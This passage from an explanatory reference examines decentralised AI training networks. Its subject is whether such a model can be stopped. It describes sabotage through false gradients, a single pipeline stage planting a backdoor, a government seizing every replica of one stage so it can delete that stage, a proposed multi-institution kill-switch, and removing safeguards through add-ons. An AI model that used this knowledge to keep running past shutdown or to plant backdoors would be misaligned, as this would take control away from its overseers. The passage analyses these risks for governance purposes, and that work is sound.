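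The argument applies only while the weights are still changing. False gradients have no effect once training is over. An outsider could still send false activations, but these would spoil only the answers that passed through the outsider's machines and wouldn't change the weights. A long campaign might drive away customers and then contributors. However, a model that is already influencing people and recruiting hardware is probably in use, and may have finished training.

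Even during training, the network could restore an earlier checkpoint and check more batches, so the attackers would have to keep paying or strike before anyone responded.

Anyone who wanted to ruin a harmless model could use the same weakness. In the October essay, Long expects some people to disrupt training whatever it costs, and mentions that one coalition might try to derail another's run. That could make economic sense for a competitor. Sabotage may not cost much either. With the deposit calculated earlier for 1% checking, a saboteur loses 0.79 payments on average for each false batch, while an honest peer spends 0.8 payments on the work. Faking a tenth of all the work would therefore cost about a tenth of the training bill (this reference's calculation). In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, an unchecked attack by only about one machine in 16 in each affected stage was enough to destroy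 a model.

Weak checking could also make a model more dangerous. Someone who can send false results undetected could plant a backdoor instead of wrecking the training, as Ersoy and colleagues did from a single middle stage. It would be a mistake to leave the checks weak just to keep a way of stopping the model in an emergency.

Even with perfect checking, a government could stop the model without physical force, because checking can't prevent honest machines from quitting. Suppose a government supplied 30% of the machines in the same 32-stage network and did all its work correctly. If the network randomly reassigned machines to stages every day, the government would have about a 90% chance of holding all five replicas of some stage at least once in a month. It could then switch them all off and delete that stage's weights. This would fail if the network had a usable backup. A hostile state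 could also use this method.

A deliberate switch would be safer than either method. The network could reserve one essential stage for, say, five independent institutions, each running a replica, with a public rule that all of them stop if three vote to do so. Peers could still check the stage's work through proofs. But the institutions would have to be able to resist pressure to stop a harmless model and pressure to keep a dangerous one running. The network would also no longer be one that nobody controls. (The government example and this proposal are this reference's own.)

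### Is a model that can't be copied safer?

The best safety argument for non-extractable weights is that nobody can copy them and remove the safeguards. With an open model, one person can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and publish the result. In Protocol Learning, Long expects changes to the model to go through collective governance, which would require many participants to agree before anyone could remove a safeguard.

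That is an advantage over open weights, but it depends on what the network lets customers do. Long mentions Petals, a volunteer network in which people can attach small trained add-ons to a shared model to change its behaviour without altering its weights. If a network allowed this without vetting the add-ons, customers could train the safeguards away without stealing the weights. Long also accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence over collective governance. All participants would profit from a more popular model.

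Governance researchers worry more about losing control of the hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that running even an open model for many users takes specialised hardware, which usually sits in large clusters where governments can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network might leave them nowhere to do so. On that view, a model that no one can copy could be harder to stop than one that everyone can download. But a non-extractable model exists only in its network and could be lost for good if the network lost a stage, whereas an open model survives in many copies (this reference's inference).

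Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They think its benefits could include spreading power more widely and training on private data that its owners won't give to a company. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful, because decentralised training doesn't reduce how much computing a model needs.

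The urgency of the problem depends on how large these networks can grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousand times less computing than the leading models of the time. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, versus fivefold for the leading models, but Epoch doubts that they will catch up this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade.

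If Long's plan to pay contributors worked, it could attract enough hardware to train a model worth worrying about, and give the owners a reason to keep that hardware running. Epoch AI estimates that a volunteer network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could train a GPT-4-scale model in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, runs on about $30 billion of equipment, and $30 billion of AI hardware would have been enough to train a leading model in 2025.
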